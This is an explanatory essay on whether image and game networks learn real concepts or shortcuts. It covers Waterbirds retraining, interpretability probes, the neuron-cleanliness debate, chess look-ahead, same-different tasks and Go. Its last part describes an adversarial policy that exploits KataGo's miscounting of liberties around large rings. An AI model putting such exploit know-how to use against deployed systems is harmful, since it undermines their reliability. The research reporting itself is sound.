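3. From pictures held back from training, they built a balanced set, with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background.
4. They fitted a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. They repeated this with ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights.

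Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1% of the photographs show blond men. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

This suggests that the network already represented the bird, because the new layer can only reweight numbers that the frozen layers already compute. If none of those numbers carried information about the bird, no choice of weights would help. Suppose h(x) has just two numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. With a weight of 1 on the bird and 2 on the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In a balanced set the background doesn't predict the bird, so refitting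 moves the background's weight towards 0 and the score towards +1. The real network behaves much like this example. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

They also tested networks with their original last layers on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Test with scenery | Test on grey |
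|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any mismatched backgrounds and did worse than chance on its worst group. With the scenery removed, it classified the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. The network in the last row could not have learned scenery as a cue, but it still scored 20 points lower when scenery was present. Some of the errors in the other rows may therefore occur because scenery makes the bird harder to make out.

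The network may have learned to recognise birds before it saw Waterbirds, because ImageNet has dozens of bird categories. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a 0 or a 1 above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely, as in the earlier study. But a new last layer could still tell 7s from 9s, or coats from dresses, in the lower half. It couldn't do the same for cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. When the digit was wrong in just 1% of the training pictures, the new layer could identify the car or truck almost as accurately as a network trained without the digit. In these experiments, then, training suppressed a core feature only when the cue was perfect and the feature was difficult.

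The method also does less to make a network use shape. Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gives 81.4%, so the earlier layers evidently have to change too.

Kirichenko and colleagues describe several later studies. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from group DRO, which supports the view that the problem is mainly how the network weights its features. Qiu and colleagues removed the need for a balanced set by giving more weight to held-out images on which the network had a high loss. Lee and colleagues found that the best layers to retrain depend on the kind of distribution shift, so retraining the last layer isn't always the best choice.

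### Looking for concepts inside

Researchers also look for concepts directly, for example with network dissection, which compares single units with regions that people have outlined and labelled in photographs. Bau and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the early evidence that units can match recognisable concepts. To test whether a unit detects dogs, researchers mark the places where it is most active, then divide the area shared by those places and the outlined dogs by the total area that either covers. If the unit's marked area is 1,000 pixels, the dogs cover 1,500 and 500 are in both, the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The original study counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, which is a low threshold, although random overlap would usually score far lower.

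Another method is to trace the weights from unit to unit. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this for InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. They found units that detect curves by combining detectors for short lines, each angled to match the curve at that point. In a later layer, a car detector had positive weights for windows in the upper part of its patch of the image and for wheels in the lower part. A unit like this responds to the arrangement of parts, at least within its patch.

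The most common tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from the network's recorded activity. The refitted last layer is also a probe, except that its output replaces the network's answer.

The standard objection to probes is that they can find information that the network never uses. The raw pixels of a photograph also contain the information that a cow is present, but nobody would say that the pixels have the concept. A probe may also learn to compute the concept itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used a standard analysis to find brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Probing and several related methods can likewise give plausible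 explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A sensible precaution is to train the same probe on an untrained network and measure how much accuracy the network's training adds.

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a concept by intervening on its activity. They set part of the activity to zero (ablation), replace it with activity recorded from a different input (patching), or push it in a chosen direction (steering), and watch whether the output changes. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour of a language model. Interventions can also mislead, and Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses in their warning. Damaging almost any part of a network changes something, so an effect counts as evidence only if it is larger than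 that of a similar change elsewhere in the network.

### A chess network that finds the move and plays another

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) combines all these tools to study the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself. The network is a 15-layer transformer rather than a convolutional network. During play, it guides a search through possible continuations, but the main experiments use only the probabilities it assigns to legal moves without search.

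The researchers took puzzles with one clearly winning line and checked which move the network ranked first at each depth. To do this, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the normal output stage. In many of these puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output didn't. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

Jenner and colleagues had earlier found that the network looks ahead, in the sense that its activity represents later moves in the winning line and its answer depends on them. Sandmann and colleagues used the same filters to select puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and got 23,601 solved and 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The filters favour unusual positions, so these counts don't show how often the network fails in general. It solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles.

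Look-ahead also worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the solved ones. Probes on an untrained network did worse. The researchers also cut a single connection that carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the first one. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this changed the odds of the correct move more than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network at once.

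Luck may explain some of these cases. The early and middle layers favour attacking moves, and most of the solutions are checks or captures, so a crude preference for attack would sometimes pick the right move. Among puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the connection displaced it only 29.9% of the time. In the rest, either the information took other routes or something besides look-ahead supported the move. But 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved after the last layer's attention step, when only one step of processing remained, and luck seems a less likely explanation that late.

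The network usually replaces the solution with a more cautious move. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet the network's second output, which estimates who will win, rates the position after the correct move more highly than the one after the chosen move in 97.0% of these puzzles.

To test whether a learned preference for safety was the cause, the researchers measured how much the network favours moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They calculated which change in the network's activity would weaken this preference and applied it just before the last layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, while random changes of the same kind helped much less. Some of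 the gain may come from more aggressive play, which puzzles reward, because the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had got right. But it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, nearly twice that share, so the change probably does more than make the network attack.

The network isn't trained to be this cautious. Leela learns to match how often a search visits each move, and on the forgotten puzzles the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a habit that is sensible in ordinary positions and also applies it in rare ones where it is wrong. Overall, the last layer still improves play, raising the network's rating in their tournament from 1,670 to 2,268, the largest gain from any layer.

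### How tidy are the neurons?

It is easier to tell whether a network uses a concept if the concept has its own unit. For years, most researchers thought such dedicated units were rare. A famous unit in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for mixed units like this was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

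In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was largely a misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car unit responded to a V shape found in both. When researchers first studied the original InceptionV1, almost none of the units in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its design, keeping the size and data the same, and 99–100% of those units were then easy to interpret. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one thing. For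 example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what a neuron adds to a language model's output instead of what makes it active. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. In one of their examples, a neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Because these inputs have nothing in common, network dissection, which classifies units by their inputs, would count such a neuron as mixed, even though it always adds the same word.

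Tigges and colleagues, in a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested a larger language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on the few neurons that are strongly active. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, reports a similar test on 23 models. In the largest Gemma 3 model, 21.5% of neurons were needed to stay within the same rise in loss, compared with 37.9% in the smallest, but the number needed was about twenty times as large. An explanation of one answer may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is clear.

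Other critics doubt how much has been shown. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

The dispute is less decisive for image classifiers than it looks, because most of the new evidence comes from language models. An easily interpreted neuron can also represent a surface cue, since a neuron that responds only to grass is as easy to interpret as one that responds only to cows.

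### The same skull, drawn in two ways

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, raise a different worry, that a network can give perfect answers from a badly organised representation. They used very small networks that take the position of a pixel and return its colour, so each network draws a single picture. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. The pictures it descended from were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull. The researchers then took a second network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull. The pictures from the two networks look identical.

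Each unit also has a value at every pixel, so its activity can be viewed as an image. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, nothing is symmetric until the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other.

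The experiment shows that two networks can produce the same output while working very differently inside. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can agree on all observed data and disagree after an intervention. But drawing one picture is a poor model of learning a concept. The second network never had to handle new cases, so its training didn't reward it for discovering symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain and acknowledge that much more data might lead a network to unify what it has learned.

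Their evidence about large models is more limited. In all three trials, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. The later GPT-4 got both sums right. It may have a single procedure for adding, or it may just have separate procedures for more cases than GPT-3.

A network can have a fractured concept even if each of its neurons does only one job. Suppose a network has one neuron for cows in meadows, another for cows in barns and a third for cows on roads. The network would do well in Cammarata's audit because each neuron does one job, but nothing in it represents cows in general. Cammarata reports that a small InceptionV1 has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has many neurons for specific cars. The larger network's concept of a car may or may not be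 fractured, depending on whether later layers combine these neurons' outputs, and we can't determine that by counting jobs per neuron.

### Having a concept and acting on it

Freiesleben's definition requires activity that correlates with the concept and plays a role in the prediction. By that definition, the Waterbirds network has something of the concept of a waterbird, because the bird contributes to the score in every picture, even when the background outweighs it. Likewise, the chess network's look-ahead raises the probability of the winning move, but the network then plays a different one. It would be too strong to say that either network does not use the concept, since the concept influences the output but something else influences it more. The clearest case of a concept that training left out is the network that always had a digit to rely on, because no new last layer could recover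 the cars and trucks from it.

A network can give the same wrong answer whether it lacks a concept or has the concept but gives it too little weight. If the concept is there, retraining the last layer on a few balanced pictures may be enough, but if it is missing, the earlier layers need retraining. Fracture makes it harder to tell which problem a network has. A developer could take the network with three cow neurons, refit its last layer on cows in meadows, in barns and on roads, and get excellent results in all three settings. The network might still miss a cow on a beach, because reweighting can't create a neuron that responds to cows there.

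## Can convolutional networks learn a relation such as "same" or "different"?

A filter can respond to a cow's hide, horns or outline, which are visible parts of the animal, but whether two shapes are the same depends on both of them. Suppose each picture shows two shapes side by side, and each is a star or a ring. Pictures with two stars or two rings are labeled "same", and the rest are labeled "different". A star on the left is equally common under both labels, and so is a star on the right, so detecting only one of the shapes doesn't help the network predict the label.

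Adding up evidence from each shape can't solve the task either. Suppose a star on the left adds a to the score, a star on the right adds b, and every picture gets a constant c. Two stars score a + b + c and two rings score c, while the mixed pictures score a + c and b + c. Both pairs of scores add up to a + b + 2c, so the "same" pictures can't both score above zero while the "different" ones both score below it. A network with more layers can solve the problem by devoting one unit to two stars and another to two rings, but neither unit will respond to two hexagons, because only the rule itself carries over to new shapes. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that the network has to describe two objects separately and then base its answer on how the descriptions relate, which ordinary classification never requires.

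### Shallow networks and many arrangements

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) tested convolutional networks on 23 problems that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. Each problem shows black outlines on a white background and has a hidden rule. In problem 1, the question is whether two random outlines are identical apart from position. Other questions are about spatial arrangement, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two.

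In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on a million pictures per problem. The networks learned many of the spatial problems well but did worse on those that involved sameness. The best network stayed near chance on the hardest problem, in which one shape is the mirror image of the other across the line midway between them. The paper reports that people needed about six examples on average. It also describes an experiment in which newborn ducklings learned sameness from a single example.

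The 23 problems differ in their pictures as well as their rules, so Kim and colleagues also made pictures that could be used for both kinds of question. Each showed two small square patterns, such as 4×4 grids of light and dark pixels, on a blank background. They labeled the pictures either by arrangement (side by side or one above the other) or by whether the two patterns were identical. They generated 20 million pictures for each training run, so the accuracy during training reflects performance on new pictures.

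The networks learned the spatial question almost at once in every run. On the sameness question, more than half of the runs never got above chance when the background was wider than 60 pixels. Making the patterns bigger had no visible effect, even though there are 65,536 possible 4×4 patterns and more than 500 trillion 7×7 ones, so the networks can't have been memorising patterns.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learn "subtraction templates", which are filters with a positive region and a negative region. If any two identical patterns fall on the two regions, their contributions cancel. But each template works for only one displacement between the patterns. Two 4×4 patterns can have about 1,400 displacements on a 30×30 background and about 62,000 on a 180×180 one, which would explain why background size mattered so much. The templates remain a hypothesis, since the researchers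 inferred them from the networks' failures and did not look for them inside the networks.

The difficulty disappeared when Kim and colleagues put each pattern in a separate picture and passed the pictures through two copies of the same network. They concluded that standard networks lack a way to separate objects, and that abstract visual reasoning may need attention, working memory and other feedback processes.

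### A deeper network and a change of drawing style

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, objected that these networks were small. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on 28,000 pictures per problem. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems without feedback connections. Depth seems to matter, since *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that networks of the ResNet family exceed 99% on problem 1 while the eight-layer AlexNet stays at chance.

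Funke and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for other pictures, and another experiment in the same paper supports the warning. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it classified 99.95% correctly. When they changed the thickness or colour of the lines, its accuracy fell almost to chance. People scored about 90% whether the lines were black or white.

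Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, applied this kind of test to sameness. They kept the rule of problem 1 but drew the shapes in nine new styles. They took pretrained ResNets, trained them further on the original outlines only, and tested them on all ten styles. The table gives the AUROC of a ResNet-50, which is the probability that it scores a "same" picture higher than a "different" one. Guessing gives 0.5.

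| Test pictures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original outlines | above 0.9 |
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open polygons | 0.8 or more |
| Thicker lines, scrambled polygons | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Coloured lines, filled shapes, bent lines, arrows | 0.7 or less |

The networks did best on the styles that looked most like the training pictures, and this held for networks with 18 to 152 layers. A network that had learned the rule should do equally well whether or not the shapes are filled in.

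Because training on one style of drawing is narrow, Puebla and Bowers also trained networks on nine styles and tested them on the tenth. Results improved, but every network still did poorly on the bent lines. In the version that gave the networks the most help, they trained them on all ten styles, also taught them to judge whether the lower shape was to the right of the upper one, and then tested them on four new styles. The networks judged position almost perfectly in the new drawings, so they could evidently locate the shapes. Their scores on sameness were 0.7 to 0.8 for rectangles and 0.7 or less for the other three styles. They usually erred by scoring different pairs as "same".

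Separating the shapes, as Kim and colleagues had done, did not fully solve the problem. When Puebla and Bowers gave each shape its own picture and trained networks on irregular polygons, the networks still did poorly on bent lines and scrambled polygons.

### A missing capacity or a missing method?

For its 2021 article *Same or Different?*, Quanta Magazine asked several researchers what these failures meant. Puebla and Chaz Firestone, who studies visual cognition at Johns Hopkins University, took them as evidence that current convolutional networks lack a fundamental reasoning capability, which neither more data nor cleverer training will supply. Puebla thought such networks might be part of a solution if something were added. In their paper, Puebla and Bowers suggest that the addition might be symbolic machinery that represents objects separately from their roles in the relation and binds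 objects to roles as needed.

Funke agreed that the networks in Puebla's experiments were not generalising the concept, but recommended great care before claiming that convolutional networks in general can't learn it. Adam Santoro of DeepMind also warned against treating a lack of evidence that they can learn it as evidence that they can't. He said that neural networks can in principle approximate any function, and that it is up to researchers to find the conditions under which they learn the desired one.

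Santoro's mathematical point shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. But the claim that more data won't help also goes beyond the experiments, since training on more styles did help. The failure of several training methods doesn't show that another would fail. Better generalisation would not answer Ricci's separate objection that children, birds and bees learn such relations from a few examples.

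### Better pretraining

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) varied the networks' pretraining. They then trained each network on 6,400 pictures of paired squiggles like those in problem 1 and tested it on new squiggles and three other kinds of object. The table shows the median accuracy of five runs.

| Network | Earlier training | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
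|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 85% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| ResNet-50 | captioned pictures (CLIP) | 98% | 83% | 87% | 82% |
| Transformer | ImageNet labels | 95% | 66% | 58% | 61% |
| Transformer | captioned pictures (CLIP) | 99.6% | 98% | 99% | 97% |

Without pretraining, what the 50-layer network learned did not transfer even to new squiggles, so depth alone does not explain Funke and colleagues' success. Pretraining on captioned pictures helped both convolutional networks and transformers a great deal. The best transformer also got 80–90% right on realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects, where two copies of an object differ in angle and lighting. The convolutional networks did not do so consistently.

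The choice of training pictures also affected what the network learned about sameness. When the researchers trained the same transformer on coloured, textured shapes, it scored 100% on those and 50% on squiggles. It had learned to compare surfaces, and it labelled as "same" 89% of pairs that shared colour and texture but differed in shape. After training on plain grey shapes, it labelled only 2% of such pairs "same". A network can therefore learn a surface cue for a relation as well as for an object.

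Tartaglini and colleagues also ran Puebla and Bowers' tests. A ResNet-50 with ImageNet pretraining failed much as before. The transformer, trained only on squiggles, was perfect or nearly perfect on most of the nine styles but failed on bent lines and did worse on arrows. On the four other styles, it ranged from chance to well above chance but never came near a perfect score.

Part of the explanation is that the two bent lines in a "different" pair are mirror images. When Tartaglini and colleagues made mirror-image pairs of handwritten characters, the transformer's accuracy dropped from 98% to 52%, because it labeled nearly all of them "same". Developers often flip pictures at random during pretraining, which teaches a network to treat a mirrored object as the same object. This is reasonable for photographs of cows, but problem 1 counts mirror images as different. The researchers also propose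 that the network learned a loose similarity threshold from squiggles, and that different rectangles are often similar enough to exceed it. The threshold can't fully explain the result, because AUROC doesn't depend on it and was only slightly above chance for rectangles.

### Learning across many small tasks

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, went back to the small networks of Kim and colleagues and changed only the training method. They treated each of Puebla and Bowers' ten original styles as a task and divided the pictures into short episodes. An episode contains 4 to 10 labelled practice pictures in one style and three more pictures for a test. A copy of the network takes a training step on the practice pictures and then answers the test pictures. If P is the loss on the practice pictures, Q the loss on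 the test pictures, θ the starting weights and α the step size, training minimises the sum over episodes of

Q(θ − α·∇P(θ))

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the pictures the network has just seen. This method, a form of meta-learning, optimizes the starting weights so that practice on some pictures improves the network's answers on others. Comparing the two shapes helps with every picture, whereas a feature specific to the practice pictures, such as the angle of one corner, helps little with the others.

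The six-layer network stayed around chance with ordinary training, but meta-learning on the same pictures made it almost perfect on new pictures in all ten styles. Gupta and colleagues then left out one style at a time from training. Accuracy on the missing style was about 95% or higher, except for arrows, bent lines and scrambled polygons. It was lowest on bent lines, but still consistently above chance.

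This disproves the strong claim that no change of training could help a plain convolutional network, and the training used neither captions nor ImageNet. But the test was easier than Puebla's, because the network learned from nine styles instead of one and apparently also trained on a few labelled examples of the new style. Gupta and colleagues didn't test it on the four further styles. Tartaglini and colleagues' model largely passes the one-style test, but it is a transformer, not a convolutional network. No convolutional network in these studies learned sameness from a single style and applied it to all the others.

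The sceptical interpretation persists. In *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties* (2025), Kellman, Baker and colleagues summarised the evidence as suggesting that networks trained to classify images do not access same-different relations. Nguyen, Mo and colleagues studied richer relations in *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025). They found that standard measures of image similarity, including CLIP's, match pictures by colour, shape and category. People also see a likeness between two pictures that show quite different things changing over time.

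*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) gives meta-learning some indirect support. It compared two networks trained on the same varied set of visual tasks, and the one that had to work out each task from examples predicted human behaviour better. The study did not test sameness. In November 2026, *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* still described the gap between fitting the training distribution and generalising systematically as a central problem for visual puzzles.

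### Patterns made by a rule

*Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations* (Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues, 2024) examines relations between pixels rather than between shapes. A cellular automaton starts with a row of cells in random states, such as black or white. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its k nearest neighbours. Stacking the successive rows produces a picture. The researchers tested whether three convolutional networks could distinguish such pictures from copies with the pixels shuffled. Counting black pixels doesn't help, because both versions have the same number.

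A rule is a table with one entry for every combination of states that a cell and its neighbours can have. With n states and k neighbours, the table has n^(k+1) entries, and Lei and colleagues measure a rule's difficulty by the logarithm of that number, S = (k + 1)·ln n. The simplest rules, with two states and two neighbours, have 8 entries and S = 2.08, and the networks learned to recognise nearly all of them perfectly. As S approached 10 (about 22,000 entries), performance fell steeply towards the level of guessing. Retraining all the layers moved the drop to somewhat harder rules but did not remove it.

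A lack of data probably didn't cause the failure, since each network trained on 4,000 pictures of 224×224 pixels, and each picture shows about 50,000 applications of the rule. Earlier work had proved that convolutional filters can represent any rule of this kind, so suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them. Difficulty seeing global shape doesn't explain the failure either. The pattern fills the whole picture, but each application of the rule involves only a small neighbourhood.

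Lei and colleagues also joined pictures made by two rules, one on the left and one on the right. Performance mostly depended on the easier rule, even when its part covered only a fifth of the picture, much as the networks of Shah and colleagues relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. When both rules were moderately hard, the network did worse than with the easier one alone. Lei and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is inherent in convolutional networks. That is a broad claim to base on three architectures and artificial pictures, and they did not try adversarial training, transformers or anything like Gupta and colleagues' episodes.

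## Why do superhuman Go programs misjudge positions that amateurs can read?

Whether a group of stones in Go is about to die depends, like sameness, on how the parts of a position relate to one another. Programs built on convolutional networks have outplayed the best human players since 2016, but in 2022 researchers found that the strongest of these programs regularly lose from a kind of position that a weak amateur could judge correctly.

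### Liberties and search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19×19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four liberties. An empty point counts as one liberty even if it touches three stones of the group. A player captures an opponent's group by occupying all its liberties (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*).

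A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe for good, because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with fewer is usually captured. "Group in danger" is therefore a much more precise concept than "cow".

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network with a search, as the chess engine Leela Chess Zero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the version they attacked. Its convolutional network takes a position and produces two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move, called the policy, and an estimate of the chance of winning, called the value. The search builds a tree of continuations and normally adds one position per visit. Where KataGo is to move, the search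 follows the move with the highest

V + α·P·√(N − 1)/(1 + n)

Here V is the average value of the positions already examined after the move, and P is the move's probability according to the policy. N counts the positions examined from this point in the tree, n counts those examined after the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good, and the second favours moves that have been examined less. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to look for the move that is worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits (the largest n).

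A search like this can correct many of the network's mistakes, but it has trouble correcting one that the network repeats throughout the tree. Suppose KataGo must choose between two moves and α is 1. The network gives a quiet move elsewhere a value of 0.99 and a probability of 0.6. It gives the one move that would save a large group a value of 0.98 and a probability of 0.01, because it misjudges the danger. The search then gives the saving move only about 60 of 10,000 visits. It also rarely explores the opponent's attack on the group, because the network underrates that attack too. More visits help mainly when they reach positions that the network judges correctly, such as those just before the capture.

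Like Leela, KataGo learns from games against itself. Training moves the policy towards the search's choices and the value towards the result of the game. This makes KataGo extremely strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1 in July 2026, but only with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The head start gave Shin a 99% chance of winning the deciding game before the first move, yet most people in the Go world had expected KataGo to win the match.

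### An opponent that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its search predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's own policy. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

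The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. After the researchers added a rule against early passes, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Training against the corrected program produced a different adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

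This second adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo far stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million, when a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

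In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. It drops sharply only when the stones can no longer be saved, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but it is otherwise a poor player that ordinary amateurs can beat. It therefore has not won by becoming better at Go. The attack resembles the adversarial images in that training searched for inputs on which a network errs. It differs in that a person can see every stone on the board but can't see what was changed in those images.

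Other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, partly because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. But the adversary loses to amateurs, and a 3.5% win rate against the world's top-ranked player would normally indicate someone among the top 250 professionals, as one of the researchers pointed out in a discussion of the 2023 blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

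People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned it from the adversary's game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

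Ke Jie, the former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people can still beat the best programs in this way, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. He doesn't mention rings in the remarks reported in 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), but he traces the method to weak programs that researchers trained to beat strong ones, which fits this attack. This was a livestream remark, so it doesn't show which versions of which programs still lose.

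### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network learned a way of counting liberties that works for almost every group but fails for large rings. He explains the idea in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*:

1. A layer of 3×3 filters can move information by only one point on the board. A fact about one end of a long group therefore takes many layers to reach the other end.
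2. Each layer learns its own weights, and training favours whatever lowers the loss. A simple scheme is to pass running counts of liberties along the connected stones.
3. If the count arriving at a stone from the east is 3, and the stone has one liberty of its own, the count it sends on to the west is 4. Another count runs from west to east.
4. If the group is a chain, or branches like a tree, every liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. The counts from the different directions then add up to the right total.
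5. In a ring, a count can travel all the way round and pick up the same liberties again.

KataGo's network also summarises the whole board in a step called global pooling, but this summary doesn't by itself show which liberties belong to which group.

A small example shows the difference. Take twelve stones in a row, with one liberty each at stones 1, 4, 7 and 10, so that the group has four liberties in all. Let l_i be the number of liberties at stone i, and let the count run in one direction only. At each step, the count at stone i becomes

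c_i(t) = l_i + c_(i−1)(t − 1)

and every count starts at zero. In the open chain, nothing comes before stone 1, so its count never exceeds its own single liberty. In the ring, stone 12 comes before stone 1.

| Steps | Count at the last stone of the chain | Count at any stone of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 |
| 36 | 4 | 12 |

After twelve steps both counts are right. The chain's count then stays at 4, while the ring's goes up by 4 with every circuit. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks, normally with two convolutional layers each, which is enough for a count to go round a ring of this size several times. The rings in the actual games are usually much larger.

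Now suppose the stones surrounding the ring have six liberties. The ring has four, so it will lose the race unless its owner acts at once. A network that counts eight liberties instead of four would rate the ring as safe and play elsewhere, which is what KataGo does.

To count correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from or which part of the ring a count had already covered. Wu argues that this takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn, and that training does little to encourage it. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in question occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, one appears every few years and makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers can recognise them whole.

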